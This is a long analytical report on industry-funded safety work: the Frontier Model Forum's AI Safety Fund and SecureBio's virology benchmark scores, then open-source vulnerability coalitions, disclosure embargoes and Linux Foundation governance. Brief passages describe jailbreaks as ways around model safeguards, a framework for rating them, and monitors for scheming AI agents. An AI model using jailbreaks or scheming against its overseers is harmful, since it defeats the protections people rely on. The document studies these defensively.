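SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the organisation built the test. SecureBio recruited virologists, many at an American Society of Virology conference. They had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and nearly six years on average. Sixty-eight of them wrote over 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then gave the questions to non-experts who could search the web, and removed any that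 they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of which included an image.

To set a human baseline, SecureBio gave each expert only the part of the test that covered the methods they claimed to know best. The experts averaged 22.1%, even with internet access. Models took the whole test, and SecureBio also compared them with each expert on the questions that expert had answered.

| Model | Date of release or test | Score | Share of experts outscored | Source |
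|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 37.6% | 81% | SecureBio |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% | 100% | SecureBio |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. Meridian announced the first grants two months later, so models had already passed the most natural warning threshold before the test existed. A test of this kind can fall behind quickly, but that isn't an argument against paying for VCT, because without it fewer people would have known that models had passed the threshold.

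A correct answer on VCT is one that a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio concluded from the low human scores that individual experts are worse at finding this consensus than it had expected. Models learn from the writings of thousands of researchers, so they may be especially good at predicting what a group of experts would agree on. SecureBio also found some questions on which the models consistently disagreed with the official answer. If the models are right about some of those, a model that gave only correct answers could not get a perfect score.

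### How laboratories use the test

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined what eight AI companies had published about their models' biological risks. VCT was one of the three publicly described benchmarks that appeared most often, and the only one of the three on which models were not yet close to the maximum score. Ho and Berg considered it substantially more informative than the other two, LAB-Bench and WMDP. In FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, models look for errors that its makers inserted into published laboratory instructions. WMDP often resembles a science quiz.

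The Forum has helped spread VCT. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". Opus 4.5 scored 48% on it in November 2025. OpenAI went further and gave SecureBio a week with GPT-5.5 before its release, with the filters that block dangerous biological requests switched off. It gave SecureBio similar access to GPT-5.6 Sol.

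Companies outside the Forum use VCT too. Reflection AI is not a listed member, but its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model that anyone can download, compares the model's result on the text-only questions with an expert score of 21.1%. SecureBio has made the questions available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, but has not posted them all online. Sharing them this way keeps the cost of using the test low and makes the answers less likely to end up in training data, the problem that Esposito and Zhang identified.

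In June 2026 SecureBio opened a public dashboard of its test results, covering nine companies and more than three years of models. SecureBio runs all the tests with the same settings, so readers can compare models from different companies without relying on the companies' own accounts.

The scores have less influence on companies' decisions now that each leading model beats the experts. In June 2026 Anthropic assessed whether Claude Mythos 5 could help people make known biological and chemical weapons. It treated its automated tests, which include VCT, as "one indicator among several". Anthropic would have applied its stronger protections by default because of the model's general ability and the results of red teaming. A very low score might have made Anthropic reconsider, but another high score could only support that decision.

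High scores are hard to interpret, as Ho and Berg explain. A model that does badly on a biology test probably adds little risk, but one that does well may still be of little help to an amateur who lacks practical skill, equipment or a laboratory. SecureBio has responded by building harder tests, including some in which models design proteins or write instructions for laboratory robots. It based two of its other written tests on VCT, one on molecular biology and one on especially dangerous pathogens, so the original grant has had some value beyond the 322 questions.

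### Bacteria, and a study in a real laboratory

Nemesys used its first grant to write about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. It organised them by the steps an attacker would have to complete, so that developers could see which steps a model helps with most. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum said in *Latest from the FMF* that the prompts and research papers would come out after a review of whether publishing them could help an attacker, and it said the same in its annual report that December. Such a delay may be sensible, but in the meantime other developers could not count on using work that the fund had paid for.

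The Forum has also paid for research directly. With Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, it funded a study of whether AI helps beginners carry out a real laboratory procedure. One group would have a leading AI model and the other only the internet, and the researchers would compare how many people in each group succeeded. This design addresses the main weakness of VCT, since participants have to do the work with their hands. But Ho and Berg point out that such a study may overstate how much AI helps if it supplies equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, or understate it if participants have less time than a determined attacker would.

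An independent board of biosafety and national security experts was to review the findings and decide when to release them. No company had much reason to pay for such a study alone, because the results would be relevant to every developer's models.

### The Forum's other shared services

The Forum's income was $3 million in its 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. Much of its output depends on the time of its members' specialists. It brings them together in working groups on biology, cybersecurity, protecting models from theft, and companies' safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's written plan for testing a model for severe risks and responding to any it finds.

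The Forum has made the resulting papers public. They include technical reports on how to assess dangerous capabilities, set risk thresholds, reduce risks and use outside assessors. The report on outside assessors should help the companies that have promised to hire safety auditors by the end of 2026. A shorter paper sorts the results of biological tests into those companies should publish, share only with trusted experts or keep private. The papers can give regulators and smaller developers a starting point, but they record what the members could agree on, and companies don't have to follow them.

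Information-sharing is open only to members. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to tell one another about three kinds of danger:

- weaknesses in models, such as ways to get around their safeguards
- threats, such as people trying to steal or tamper with a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons

A company that learns of a new attack can therefore warn its rivals before the attack reaches them. This information sharing is a club good. To join, a company must not only pay but also show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute to the Forum.

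The Forum's most recent shared tool rates jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting a model to do things its safeguards are meant to prevent. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a method for rating those that could help with cyberattacks. An assessor scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The combined rating is meant to help companies deal with the most dangerous jailbreaks first, much as severity scores do for ordinary software flaws.

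Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the framework. Their support makes them more likely to use the same scale, but it doesn't make the scale more likely to be right. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings and whether higher ratings correspond to greater danger. It is accepting public comments on the framework until 21 December 2026.

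### Size, speed and independence

The AI Safety Fund is small compared with similar research programmes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total for its Alignment Project, which has several partners, at £27 million, more than twice the AI Safety Fund's $12 million. The two are only partly substitutes, because the Alignment Project studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, while the Forum's fund has mostly paid for tests.

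The fund has also been slow. Second-round applicants waited about ten months between the deadline and the awards, and the best models improved considerably in that time. The Core Infrastructure Initiative named its first three projects five weeks after its launch, but it had an easier job because it was hiring developers for well-known software rather than choosing among a hundred research proposals. Meridian's closure probably caused some of the fund's delay. An outside administrator protects a fund from its sponsors, but it can shut down halfway through a round.

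The closure left the fund less independent, because the companies' own trade association now runs it. The 2025 grants don't seem to avoid awkward subjects. Apollo, for example, is building monitors for AI agents that scheme, work that could embarrass any of the sponsors. But those researchers applied while Meridian was still in charge, so the projects the Forum chooses for the remaining money will be better evidence of how it uses its control.

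One argument for the Forum is that an outside funder would find it hard to know which dangers worry the laboratories most, or to get rival companies to adopt the same test. VCT is the best evidence for this. The Forum does not say how much it gave SecureBio for the work, but if the grant was about average for its round, the fund paid some $333,000 for a test that the leading developers use and other companies can use too. SecureBio may also have had other funding, but few of the grants described in earlier sections produced anything so widely used for a comparable sum.

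Closeness to the developers has helped less in getting access to unreleased models. In 2024, the fund's rules limited its researchers to models already in use, so any warning would come too late to stop a release. SecureBio later tested unreleased models because OpenAI allowed it to. If the Forum could arrange such access for all its grant recipients, it would offer something that a philanthropist or a university could not easily provide.

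The companies called their 2023 commitment "initial" funding, but the Forum has announced no later contributions, and Amazon and Meta, which joined it in 2024, do not appear among the fund's sponsors. The four founding companies have still pooled money for other purposes. In March 2026, they and other companies gave $12.5 million for open-source security, slightly more than the AI Safety Fund has raised in total. The founders may now prefer to deal with testers directly, as OpenAI does with SecureBio, or they may see less need to show the White House that they are keeping a promise from 2023.

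The remaining $2.8 million would pay for about six more grants at the average size of those made in 2025. That could be enough for another good test or two, but not for replacing tests year after year as models improve. VCT, for example, lost much of its power to distinguish safe models from dangerous ones within about a year of its release.

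## Who free-rides, and do benefits reserved for members stop it?

Many companies that depend on shared safety work have never paid into a fund for it, but they are not necessarily free-riding, because companies also contribute code and their employees' time. In open source, this labour appears to be worth several times as much as the cash. Akrites, the consortium launched in June 2026, tries to attract more contributors by reserving some benefits for members. The strongest incentive to join is a place close to the team that handles undisclosed flaws. Members benefit most from this access when outsiders are most exposed, and AI tools are making such flaws harder to keep secret.

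### What companies gain from open source and what they give

Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024), in *The Value of Open Source Software*, estimated how much companies gain from open-source software. They scanned companies' code and public websites to see which packages firms use, then estimated what programmers would charge to rewrite them. Writing each package once would cost about $4.15 billion, while having every firm write its own copy would cost about $8.8 trillion. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, cites another finding from the same work, that firms would spend 3.5 times more on software if open source did not exist.

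The $8.8 trillion is probably far more than firms would pay, since most firms that lost a free library would buy a commercial one or share the cost of a replacement. A large benefit also doesn't show that anyone is paying too little. In the five-firm example, the firms should stop spending when another dollar brings them only a dollar's worth of benefit, however much the earlier dollars brought. A library that saves its users billions may need only one part-time maintainer, and once it has one, no work goes undone because a user pays nothing.

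Unfinished work, such as OpenSSL's backlog before Heartbleed, is better evidence of free-riding.

GitHub, the Linux Foundation and researchers at Harvard surveyed organisations for their *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report*. They estimated that respondents contribute $1.7 billion a year to open-source software, and extrapolated to about $7.7 billion for all organisations. Labour by employees and contractors made up 86% of the value, and money made up 14%. If that split holds for the larger figure, organisations give about $6.6 billion a year in labour and $1.1 billion in money, so a list of a fund's sponsors misses most of what companies give. Akamai, for example, was not one of the Core Infrastructure Initiative's first backers, but one of its employees became an OpenSSL developer.

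The survey probably makes companies look more generous than they are, because organisations that contribute a lot have more reason to answer and they put their own value on their employees' time. Much of that time also goes into features the employer wants, so a firm can contribute a great deal and still free-ride on security, as OpenSSL's early customers did.

The income of open-source organisations is just as hard to interpret. Zorz compares the Linux Foundation's $292 million in 2024 with the Apache Software Foundation's $2.4 million. The Linux Foundation's tax return for that year shows $221 million, so the larger figure may cover affiliated bodies. Apache, whose projects include Log4j, relies on volunteers and sponsorship. But many of the volunteers work on its code as part of their jobs, and their salaries don't appear in its accounts.

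Package registries can measure use much better, because their servers record every download. In September 2025 OpenSSF, Alpha-Omega and the operators of several registries, including those for Python, Rust and Java, published a joint statement, *Open Infrastructure is Not Free*. They wrote that a few organisations carry most of the cost of running the registries, while most large commercial users contribute nothing. Automated systems cause much of the traffic by downloading the same packages repeatedly instead of keeping a copy.

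Brian Fox of Sonatype, the company that runs the Java registry Maven Central, reported in 2024 that 1% of the IP addresses using it took up about 83% of its bandwidth. IP addresses are a rough stand-in for companies, since a large firm may use thousands of them and one address at a cloud provider may carry traffic for many small customers. But because use is so concentrated, a registry could probably recover most of its costs from a small number of heavy users without charging hobbyists.

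A registry can also enforce payment more easily than a software project can. Each download uses bandwidth, and the registry can slow or refuse it, so the service is closer to a club good than the packages are. The signatories suggested keeping general access free and charging heavy commercial users for faster or more reliable service. Two of them, Sonatype and the Rust Foundation, have since become founding members of Akrites, although Akrites deals with flaws in packages, not the cost of distributing them.

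### AI developers inside and outside the Forum

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum had six members: its founders Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, plus Amazon and Meta, which joined in 2024. Developers outside it included xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Some of these developers may have been unable to join. The Forum asks applicants for a record of safety work, and political rivalry would make it hard for a Chinese company to join an agreement in which American laboratories share information about their models' weaknesses.

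The only companies credited on the AI Safety Fund's page are the four founders, so Amazon and Meta either gave nothing or gave without public credit. If each had given as much as the average founder, which was under $3 million, the fund would have grown by less than half.

Although Amazon and Meta skip the Forum's fund, they are at most partial free-riders because they contribute in other ways. Both pay dues to the Forum, Amazon sponsors open-source security through Alpha-Omega, and Meta has published CyberSecEval, a set of tests of models' cybersecurity risks that other developers can use. Still, the sponsor list suggests that joining the Forum creates little pressure to pay into its fund.

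Reflection AI has used the fund's virology test without appearing among the sponsors. The sponsors should welcome this, because each additional user costs them almost nothing and the public is safer if more developers run the test. A fee would be most likely to deter the developers least interested in safety, and in Varian's weakest-link case those developers set the level of protection for everyone. A fund that wants more sponsors therefore needs to offer them something other than the safety work itself.

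### What Akrites reserves for its members

Akrites promises its fixes to everyone and gives its members a role in producing them. According to Poireault, each member must provide one to ten engineers and pay a fee that depends on which of three tiers it joins. However, FOSS Force's *Akrites Puts Up a United Front Against AI-Wielding Black Hats*, which draws on Akrites' website, describes the lowest tier as free.

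| Tier | Who can join | Fee | Benefits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premier | Operators of critical infrastructure, and the vendors and platforms they depend on | Yes | Priority in coordinating with the response team; eligibility for the governing board | FOSS Force |
| General | Organisations that can't commit many engineers | Yes | Forums and working groups; priority access to briefings; credit by name in transparency reports | FOSS Force |
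| Associate | Recognised open-source foundations and projects, if the board invites them | No | Coordination with working groups | FOSS Force |

The founders' open letter is less strict about engineers and lets participants fund them instead. The labour contributed could be substantial. At the $300,000 a year that OpenSSF's Mobilization Plan allowed for a technical post, one engineer from each of the nineteen founders would be worth $5.7 million a year, about as much as Alpha-Omega granted in 2025, and ten from each would be worth $57 million. How much of this is new depends on whether the companies hire people for Akrites or retitle people who already did this work.

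The backlog is large enough to keep the engineers busy. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations a model unusually good at finding flaws. Varun Badhwar of Endor Labs told Cybersecurity Dive that by the end of the first month, more than 23,000 vulnerabilities had been found in about 1,000 open-source projects, roughly 6,000 of them serious. Alpha-Omega's engineers in residence each handle about 11 findings a week. At that pace, 19 engineers would need about two years to handle 23,000 findings, and 190 would need eleven weeks, provided no more arrived.

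General members get the usual benefits of a trade association, such as meetings, briefings and public credit. Premier members may get something more valuable, early knowledge of unpatched flaws. The published benefits do not list advance notice, but members' own engineers staff the response team, so at least some members will know about flaws before the public does.

Advance notice is worth more than it was in 2014 because, as Akrites' founders point out, AI helps attackers turn a public patch into an attack quickly. A company that already knows about the flaw can be ready to install the patch at once, while an outsider starts testing it on the day the attackers start work. Faster attacks give organizations more reason to join and do more harm to those that don't. The harm falls on small hospitals that cannot spare an engineer as well as on rich companies that refuse to pay, though few people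 would object to it in the companies' case.

Akrites could warn operators of critical infrastructure whether or not they are members. Its founders have promised to work with these operators, governments and civil society groups to get patches installed before attackers strike. The more fully Akrites keeps this promise, the less a hospital or power company gains by paying for Premier membership. A consortium can avoid this trade-off only if it reserves benefits such as board seats or publicity for members, rather than information about danger.

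Linux distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users, already share advance notice without charging a fee. Once a project has a fix, its developers can notify the members of the private distros mailing list, who then prepare and test their packages before the public announcement. In August 2026 a subscriber to the public oss-security mailing list worried that Akrites would duplicate this work. Alan Coopersmith, writing from Oracle, replied that the distros list is involved only in the final step, disclosure. Francis Perron (2026), the director of Akrites' response team, agreed and said Akrites would use existing channels for that step. Akrites also collects reports, removes duplicates, checks which flaws are real and prepares patches.

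Akrites had not yet shown that it could do this when Perron wrote. Later in August, its chief technology officer, Christopher Robinson, told Poireault that Akrites had received thousands of reports, about 30% of them duplicates. His team had a first draft of its tools, based on VINCE, a system Carnegie Mellon University developed in 2020 to coordinate reports of flaws. Experts from member companies were to try breaking into the platform before it handled real data. Akrites plans to release the finished software for anyone to use. Robinson expected the platform to start accepting automated reports in September, but it is unclear whether it did.

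The list of Akrites founders is weak evidence that reserved benefits reduce free-riding, because at least eleven of the nineteen had already backed the Core Infrastructure Initiative, OpenSSF, its Mobilization Plan or Alpha-Omega. A better test will be how many large users that had never contributed before join, and whether they provide engineers or only pay the General tier fee.

### Can a flaw stay secret if AI tools keep finding it?

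Advance notice has value only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, questioned whether flaws found by an AI model are secret at all, since other people can run the same kind of model on the same code. He suggested that treating them as secrets might slow the fixes and make things worse.

Akrites' own case for coordination gives him some support. Akrites warns on its website that a popular library can receive the same flaw from five reporters in one week. If five well-meaning people can find it that quickly, an attacker probably can too. Robinson's estimate of 30% duplicates also supports him, but less than it may seem to. In that case, 100 reports would cover 70 different flaws, and at most 30 of those flaws, or 43%, could have been found more than once. The share would be much lower if a few conspicuous flaws attracted most of the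 duplicates.

LWN's *LLM-driven security reports disrupt coordinated disclosure* reports that maintainers are seeing other people find the same flaws during embargoes. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* describes a case from May 2026. Hyunwoo Kim had reported Dirty Frag, a flaw that lets an ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it, under an embargo due to last until 12 May. On 7 May an unrelated third party accidentally broke the embargo, and Kim published the details before all the patches were ready. iTnews calls this parallel discovery, but the third party may have worked backwards from a fix that Kim had already shared in public without explaining its importance. That would be a different weakness in the embargo, which Akrites could reduce by keeping patches private too.

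Several developers disagreed with Corbet. One replied that once the easy flaws are gone, finding real ones takes a person who knows the project well and can guide the model closely. Another had sorted through many AI-assisted reports and found that a lot of them made no sense for the project. A third wanted flaws to stay private long enough for maintainers to look for similar ones nearby. The complaint about poor reports may apply less now, because Robinson told Poireault that maintainers had faced a flood of genuine findings since the spring of 2026. The point about expertise holds up better, because a tool that finds many flaws will not necessarily find the same ones for everyone.

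On oss-security, Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) went further than Corbet, arguing that developers should refuse an embargo on flaws found by AI if it would cause any delay. They should instead finish the patch in public, Bachmeyer argued, because they cannot know who else has used the same tool and kept quiet. The person Bachmeyer was answering called it absurd to publish unfixed flaws and said that this would help attackers more than defenders.

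Both may be right, but about different flaws. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each day of finding a particular flaw. The chance that they find it during a T-day embargo is 1 − 0.99ᵀ, or about 7% for one week and 60% for 90 days. If the flaw takes rare expertise to find and the daily chance is 0.01%, the chance over 90 days is still less than 1%. These rates are invented, but they show why no single embargo length suits both kinds of flaw. A long embargo is dangerous when common tools can find the flaw, while publishing an obscure flaw immediately tells attackers about something they would probably not have found.

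Publishing a flaw reveals it to every attacker at once, so it makes sense only if it brings a fix much sooner or lets users protect themselves in the meantime. But secrecy takes up maintainers' time. Jeremy Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability handling for several large projects, wrote that their processes were "bursting at the seams" even though they never keep an embargo for longer than 90 days. Akrites could take on some of this work by checking reports and preparing patches before it contacts a project.

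Akrites could also help settle the argument, because it will see duplicate reports. If it published how often a second report of a flaw arrives before the patch is out, and how many days after the first, developers could use evidence to decide how long embargoes should last. The theory of clubs suggests that members with early warning may prefer long embargoes, so non-members should have a say in their length.

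### Who takes over an abandoned project?

Akrites has promised to act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that have nobody to receive a fix, and to publish repaired versions itself. Eli Schwartz, a developer of the Linux distribution Gentoo, attacked the idea on oss-security at the end of July, in a message quoted by Yves-Alexis Perez (2026). Schwartz had heard that Akrites would take over any project that did not fix its flaws "fast enough", and that members could pay their dues in computing credits for AI models. He accused the Linux Foundation of planning to copy people's projects and fix them without involving their authors, instead of giving those authors the financial support they had lacked for 20 years.

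David Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied that Schwartz had the terms wrong. Akrites says it will step in only where a critical package has no active maintainer, and that all other fixes will go to the original project on its maintainers' terms. This answers the charge that Akrites would punish slow projects, though much depends on how it defines "active", because a volunteer who takes two months off could look much like one who has quit. Sebastian Pipping (2026) asked for an official answer on how many weeks without a fix, or without any change to the code, would make a maintainer inactive.

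Emily Shepherd (2026) objected on legal grounds that a project keeps its copyright and licence when its maintainer leaves, and that some licences let anyone publish a modified copy only under a different name. Aaron Rainbolt (2026) thought this was a quibble. Rainbolt pointed to cJSON, an unmaintained library in which people using AI had found many vulnerabilities, and argued that without help its users would remain vulnerable permanently. If a licence required a new name, Akrites could choose one. The Linux Foundation had already done this with Valkey, its copy of the Redis database, after Redis changed its licence.

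Rainbolt is right that a renamed copy is better than no fix, but a new name makes the fix harder to distribute. Software that automatically installs new versions of a library will not switch to a library with another name, so somebody has to make the change in every product and library that uses the original. Valkey's users had followed a public quarrel and knew they had a choice to make, but many companies don't know that they run a small library like cJSON. Akrites judges success by the number of systems that install a fix, and by that standard a renamed copy may achieve little unless the package registry helps to redirect users.

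Wheeler's correction doesn't answer Schwartz's complaint about money. Companies can use a library for years without paying for it, wait until its unpaid maintainer gives up, and then help to rescue it through Akrites. The rescue would protect the public, but it would also reward the companies for waiting by giving their engineers control of the code. Alpha-Omega's grants and engineers in residence help some projects before they reach that point. Rebecca Rumbul, who heads the Rust Foundation, said in the Linux Foundation's launch announcement that Akrites itself promises maintainers money and full-time support. If it provides them, fewer projects should need rescuing.

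### Do the rival coalitions duplicate one another?

Akrites overlaps most with Athena, which the security company Chainguard announced less than two weeks earlier. SecurityWeek's *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites* notes that both aim to fix flaws before they become public and that they share many members, including Chainguard. Chainguard had said it would work with the Linux Foundation on a shared response team, but the Akrites launch announcement did not mention Athena.

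Athena began work sooner. Chainguard's Quincy Castro told Poireault that banks had used AI models to find flaws they were not equipped to fix. CX Today's *Athena Coalition Aims to Keep AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Out of Customer-Facing Systems* gives Chainguard's own figures of more than 20,000 findings processed, 2,000 patches delivered and 500 projects helped. That is about ten findings per patch, but it is not a repair rate, because some findings were probably duplicates or false alarms and one patch can close several flaws. It would be useful to know how many patches the projects' maintainers accepted.

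The other coalitions differ more. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes its alliance as building on Akrites and OpenSSF, with open technologies for repairing and disclosing flaws. The Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA) comes from FINOS, the Linux Foundation's forum for the financial industry.

| Coalition | Announced in 2026 | Led by | Main work | Source |
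|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | May | IBM and Red Hat | Repair the package versions that Red Hat's enterprise customers use | Poireault |
| Athena | June | Chainguard | Repair flaws privately with more than two dozen technology and financial firms | SecurityWeek |
| Akrites | June | Linux Foundation | Run a shared response team and return fixes to the original projects | Linux Foundation |
| OSERA | June | FINOS | Have vendors repair older versions for 12 or 24 months | Linux Foundation |
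| Open Secure AI Alliance | July | NVIDIA | Build and share open tools for security and trust in AI | NVIDIA |

Akrites and OSERA can divide the work between the latest and older versions of a package. As maintainer of last resort, Akrites promises fixes to the latest version. A bank may run a version several years old because upgrading means testing everything again, so it needs someone to rewrite the fix for the old code. OSERA plans for vendors to do this under contracts with the alliance. Lightwell similarly concentrates on the versions that Red Hat's customers already have. According to InfoQ's *Linux Foundation Launches Akrites to Protect Critical Open Source Software* (2026), Akrites responds to particular flaws, while the older OpenSSF develops standards, good practices and tools.

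The sums fit the theory that companies spend more where they can charge for the result. IBM and Red Hat committed $5 billion to Lightwell, according to SecurityWeek, which is 400 times the $12.5 million that AI and cloud companies pooled for open-source security in March. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since a company's commitment may include staff, products and several years of spending. Red Hat says that Lightwell also returns its fixes to the original projects, so non-customers will get some of the benefit. But a business that depends on paying customers has little reason to fix a package that none of them uses.

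Duplication is most harmful where the coalitions collect and hold reports. A maintainer who would have heard about a flaw from dozens of companies might now get three reports of it, from Akrites, Athena and Lightwell, which is better but still repetitive. Each coalition that holds details of an unpatched flaw also adds to the risk of a leak. In July the US government added Gold Eagle, a programme to build a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

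When it announced OSERA, the Linux Foundation warned that separate efforts risk fragmentation, new forms of lock-in and too much dependence on a few suppliers. The foundation hosts both OSERA and Akrites, so it is well placed to make them share their lists of known flaws, but it has less influence over Athena and Lightwell.

Companies that belong to several coalitions may help them avoid duplicating work. Red Hat takes part in Akrites, Lightwell, NVIDIA's alliance and OpenAI's security programme Daybreak, so its engineers could notice when two groups are working on the same flaw. But confidentiality rules may stop them from saying so unless the coalitions agree on a way to compare reports. Belonging to several groups also takes up engineers' time, and four coalitions can name the same company as a backer without getting four times as much work from it.

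Competition between coalitions could produce better tools, since no one knows yet which methods of checking and patching flaws will work best. But it also makes free-riding harder to stop, because a company that wants early warning of flaws can join whichever coalition requires the least. A coalition that demands ten engineers may lose members to one that charges only a fee.

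## Who decides what is funded, and do sponsors steer it?

Companies hold most of the votes in the consortia described so far. Open-source developers usually have one representative on the board, and the public has none. The funds seldom publish the proposals they reject, so a sponsor could block a grant without outsiders knowing. Studies of health research show that industry money can shift what scientists investigate. Newer studies of AI and social media research are consistent with this, but none covers these funds.

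### Seats and votes

The Linux Foundation has three levels of paying member, called Platinum, Gold and Silver. Under the Linux Foundation's *Amended and Restated Bylaws* (2024), each Platinum member appoints a director, up to a total of 20. The Gold members together elect three directors and the Silver members elect one. The board can then appoint up to five more at-large directors.

| Body | Companies' votes | Other votes | Advice without a vote | Source |
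|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation | Up to 24 of 29 board seats | Up to five at-large directors, one of them from the kernel developers' Technical Advisory Board | Any board of advisers the directors set up | Linux Foundation |
| Core Infrastructure Initiative | One steering-committee seat per sponsor | None announced | Seven-member advisory board | Linux Foundation |
| OpenSSF | One board seat per Premier member; up to three for all General members | One representative of non-profits and governments; the chair of the technical council | Guests of the board | OpenSSF |
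| Frontier Model Forum | One board seat per voting member | None | None listed now | Frontier Model Forum |

Half of the Linux Foundation's directors make a quorum. On a full board of 29, that means 15 directors, and eight of them could carry a decision. No company can veto a decision alone, and no corporate group can hold more than two seats. Directors must act in what they reasonably believe to be the foundation's best interests, but a Platinum member can replace its director at any time. Non-profits and government bodies can join as Associates, without a vote.

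Smaller bodies inside the foundation choose the security grants. Kerner (2014) reported in *Linux Foundation Aims to Prevent Next Heartbleed, Recruits Tech Giants* that every company contributing to the Core Infrastructure Initiative would sit on its steering committee. Each had pledged $100,000 a year, so Google and NetApp had equal votes. Zemlin promised not to impose direction on the projects, which left developers free to run their own work, but the committee still chose which developers got money.

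The Initiative's seven advisers, including the security expert Bruce Schneier and the kernel developer Alan Cox, could only recommend projects. One adviser worked for Google. Another, Matthew Green, had co-founded the Open Crypto Audit Project, which the committee chose in its first round to audit OpenSSL. OpenSSL plainly needed an audit, but expert advisers can evidently have their own interests even when no sponsor is involved.

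OpenSSF charges Premier members $250,000, or $270,000 if they are new to the Linux Foundation, and gives each a board seat. By October 2021, 17 companies had signed up as Premier members. General members pay between $5,000 and $50,000, depending on how many people they employ, and elect one director for every ten of them, up to three. Ten companies with at least 5,000 employees each would therefore pay $500,000 between them for one seat, twice the $250,000 Premier fee, while ten small companies would pay $50,000. Universities, open-source foundations and government bodies join free and nominate people for a single seat, which the board fills.

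OpenSSF's technical council awards small technical grants, so technical experts control part of the money. The council's chair also sits on OpenSSF's board, whose meetings are private under the charter unless the board decides otherwise. OpenSSF's *Participation Agreement* allows the board to amend the charter only with the approval of its parent, the Linux Foundation, which can therefore veto changes to the rules but not individual grants. At Alpha-Omega, the larger grant-maker, three of the four leaders work for sponsors.

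The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* listed six companies in 2025. If all six had a vote, the four that sponsor the AI Safety Fund held a majority on the Forum's board, while the fund's four philanthropic donors had no seat. When it launched, the Forum promised in *Our purpose* to create an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds to help guide its priorities. The Forum was still promising one on its website in 2024, but its current description of its governance doesn't mention it. The companies' control over the fund increased in 2025, when the fund's outside administrator closed. It is unclear whether the Forum's directors vote on individual grants or leave those decisions to staff and reviewers.

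### How individuals lost their vote at the Linux Foundation

Until January 2016, anyone could join the Linux Foundation for $99 a year and help choose two of its directors. Platinum members, who paid $500,000 a year, then had ten seats, Gold members had three and Silver members had one, according to Softpedia's *The Linux Foundation No Longer Allows Community Representation*. The kernel developers' representative held another seat, so individual members helped choose two of the 17 directors.

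The Linux Foundation's old by-laws had let individual affiliates recommend or appoint at-large directors, according to Information Age's *Linux Foundation causes uproar by quietly removing community representation from its board*. The board deleted that clause on 15 January. Individual members became "individual supporters", who still got an email address and discounts. One of them asked The Register (2016) why the foundation had cancelled his recurring payment. The Register put questions to the foundation and got no reply.

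Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer, compared the old and new by-laws and publicised the change. He connected it with Karen Sandler, who had announced her candidacy for one of the individuals' seats in September 2015. Sandler ran the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that gives free-software projects legal help. It was funding a German lawsuit accusing VMware of breaking the GPL, the licence that covers Linux. The GPL lets companies change the code but requires them to release the source if they distribute their versions. VMware was a member of the Linux Foundation and one of the Core Infrastructure Initiative's first sponsors. Garrett speculated that the lawsuit was behind the change, according to LWN's *Garrett* (2016).

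In a Linux Foundation statement, Zemlin denied that the board's structure had changed. He wrote that the same people were still directors and that the ratio of corporate to community directors was the same. The board had voted to keep Larry Augustin and Bdale Garbee as individual directors, and the kernel developers still appointed one. He said the foundation wanted to offer individual supporters better value and to recruit community directors the way similar organisations did. He also condemned the personal and often sexist abuse directed at Sandler.

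Grant Likely, who held the kernel developers' seat, had voted for the bylaw change. He wrote in *The Linux Foundation changes its bylaws* (glikely, 2016) that it had been "under discussion for years" and that the individual class had not represented developers well. Readers asked what had been wrong with that class, and one who requested a refund got it without difficulty.

Zemlin was right about who sat on the board, but Garrett's complaint was about who could choose its members. Individuals had lost that power to a board on which companies held most of the votes. CIO's *Why did Linux Foundation cut independent board seats* slightly overstated the change when it reported that corporate members now selected the entire board, because the kernel developers kept their seat. According to Garrett's *Zemlin on the Linux Foundation's by-law changes* (posted as mjg59, 2016), people at a social event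 attached to the developers' annual summit elected the Technical Advisory Board, which chose a chair, who by convention joined the foundation's board. That gave developers who could attend a say, whereas anyone who paid $99 could take part in the old elections.

The timing fits both accounts. About two months before the change was reported, someone who tried to join as an individual got an email saying the foundation was still working on the programme. So the change was under way by about November 2015, after Sandler's announcement but well before the vote. Board minutes from before September 2015 could show whether the directors had already planned to end the elections. Without them, the only direct evidence of why any director voted as they did is Likely's account, which is a defence of Likely's own vote.

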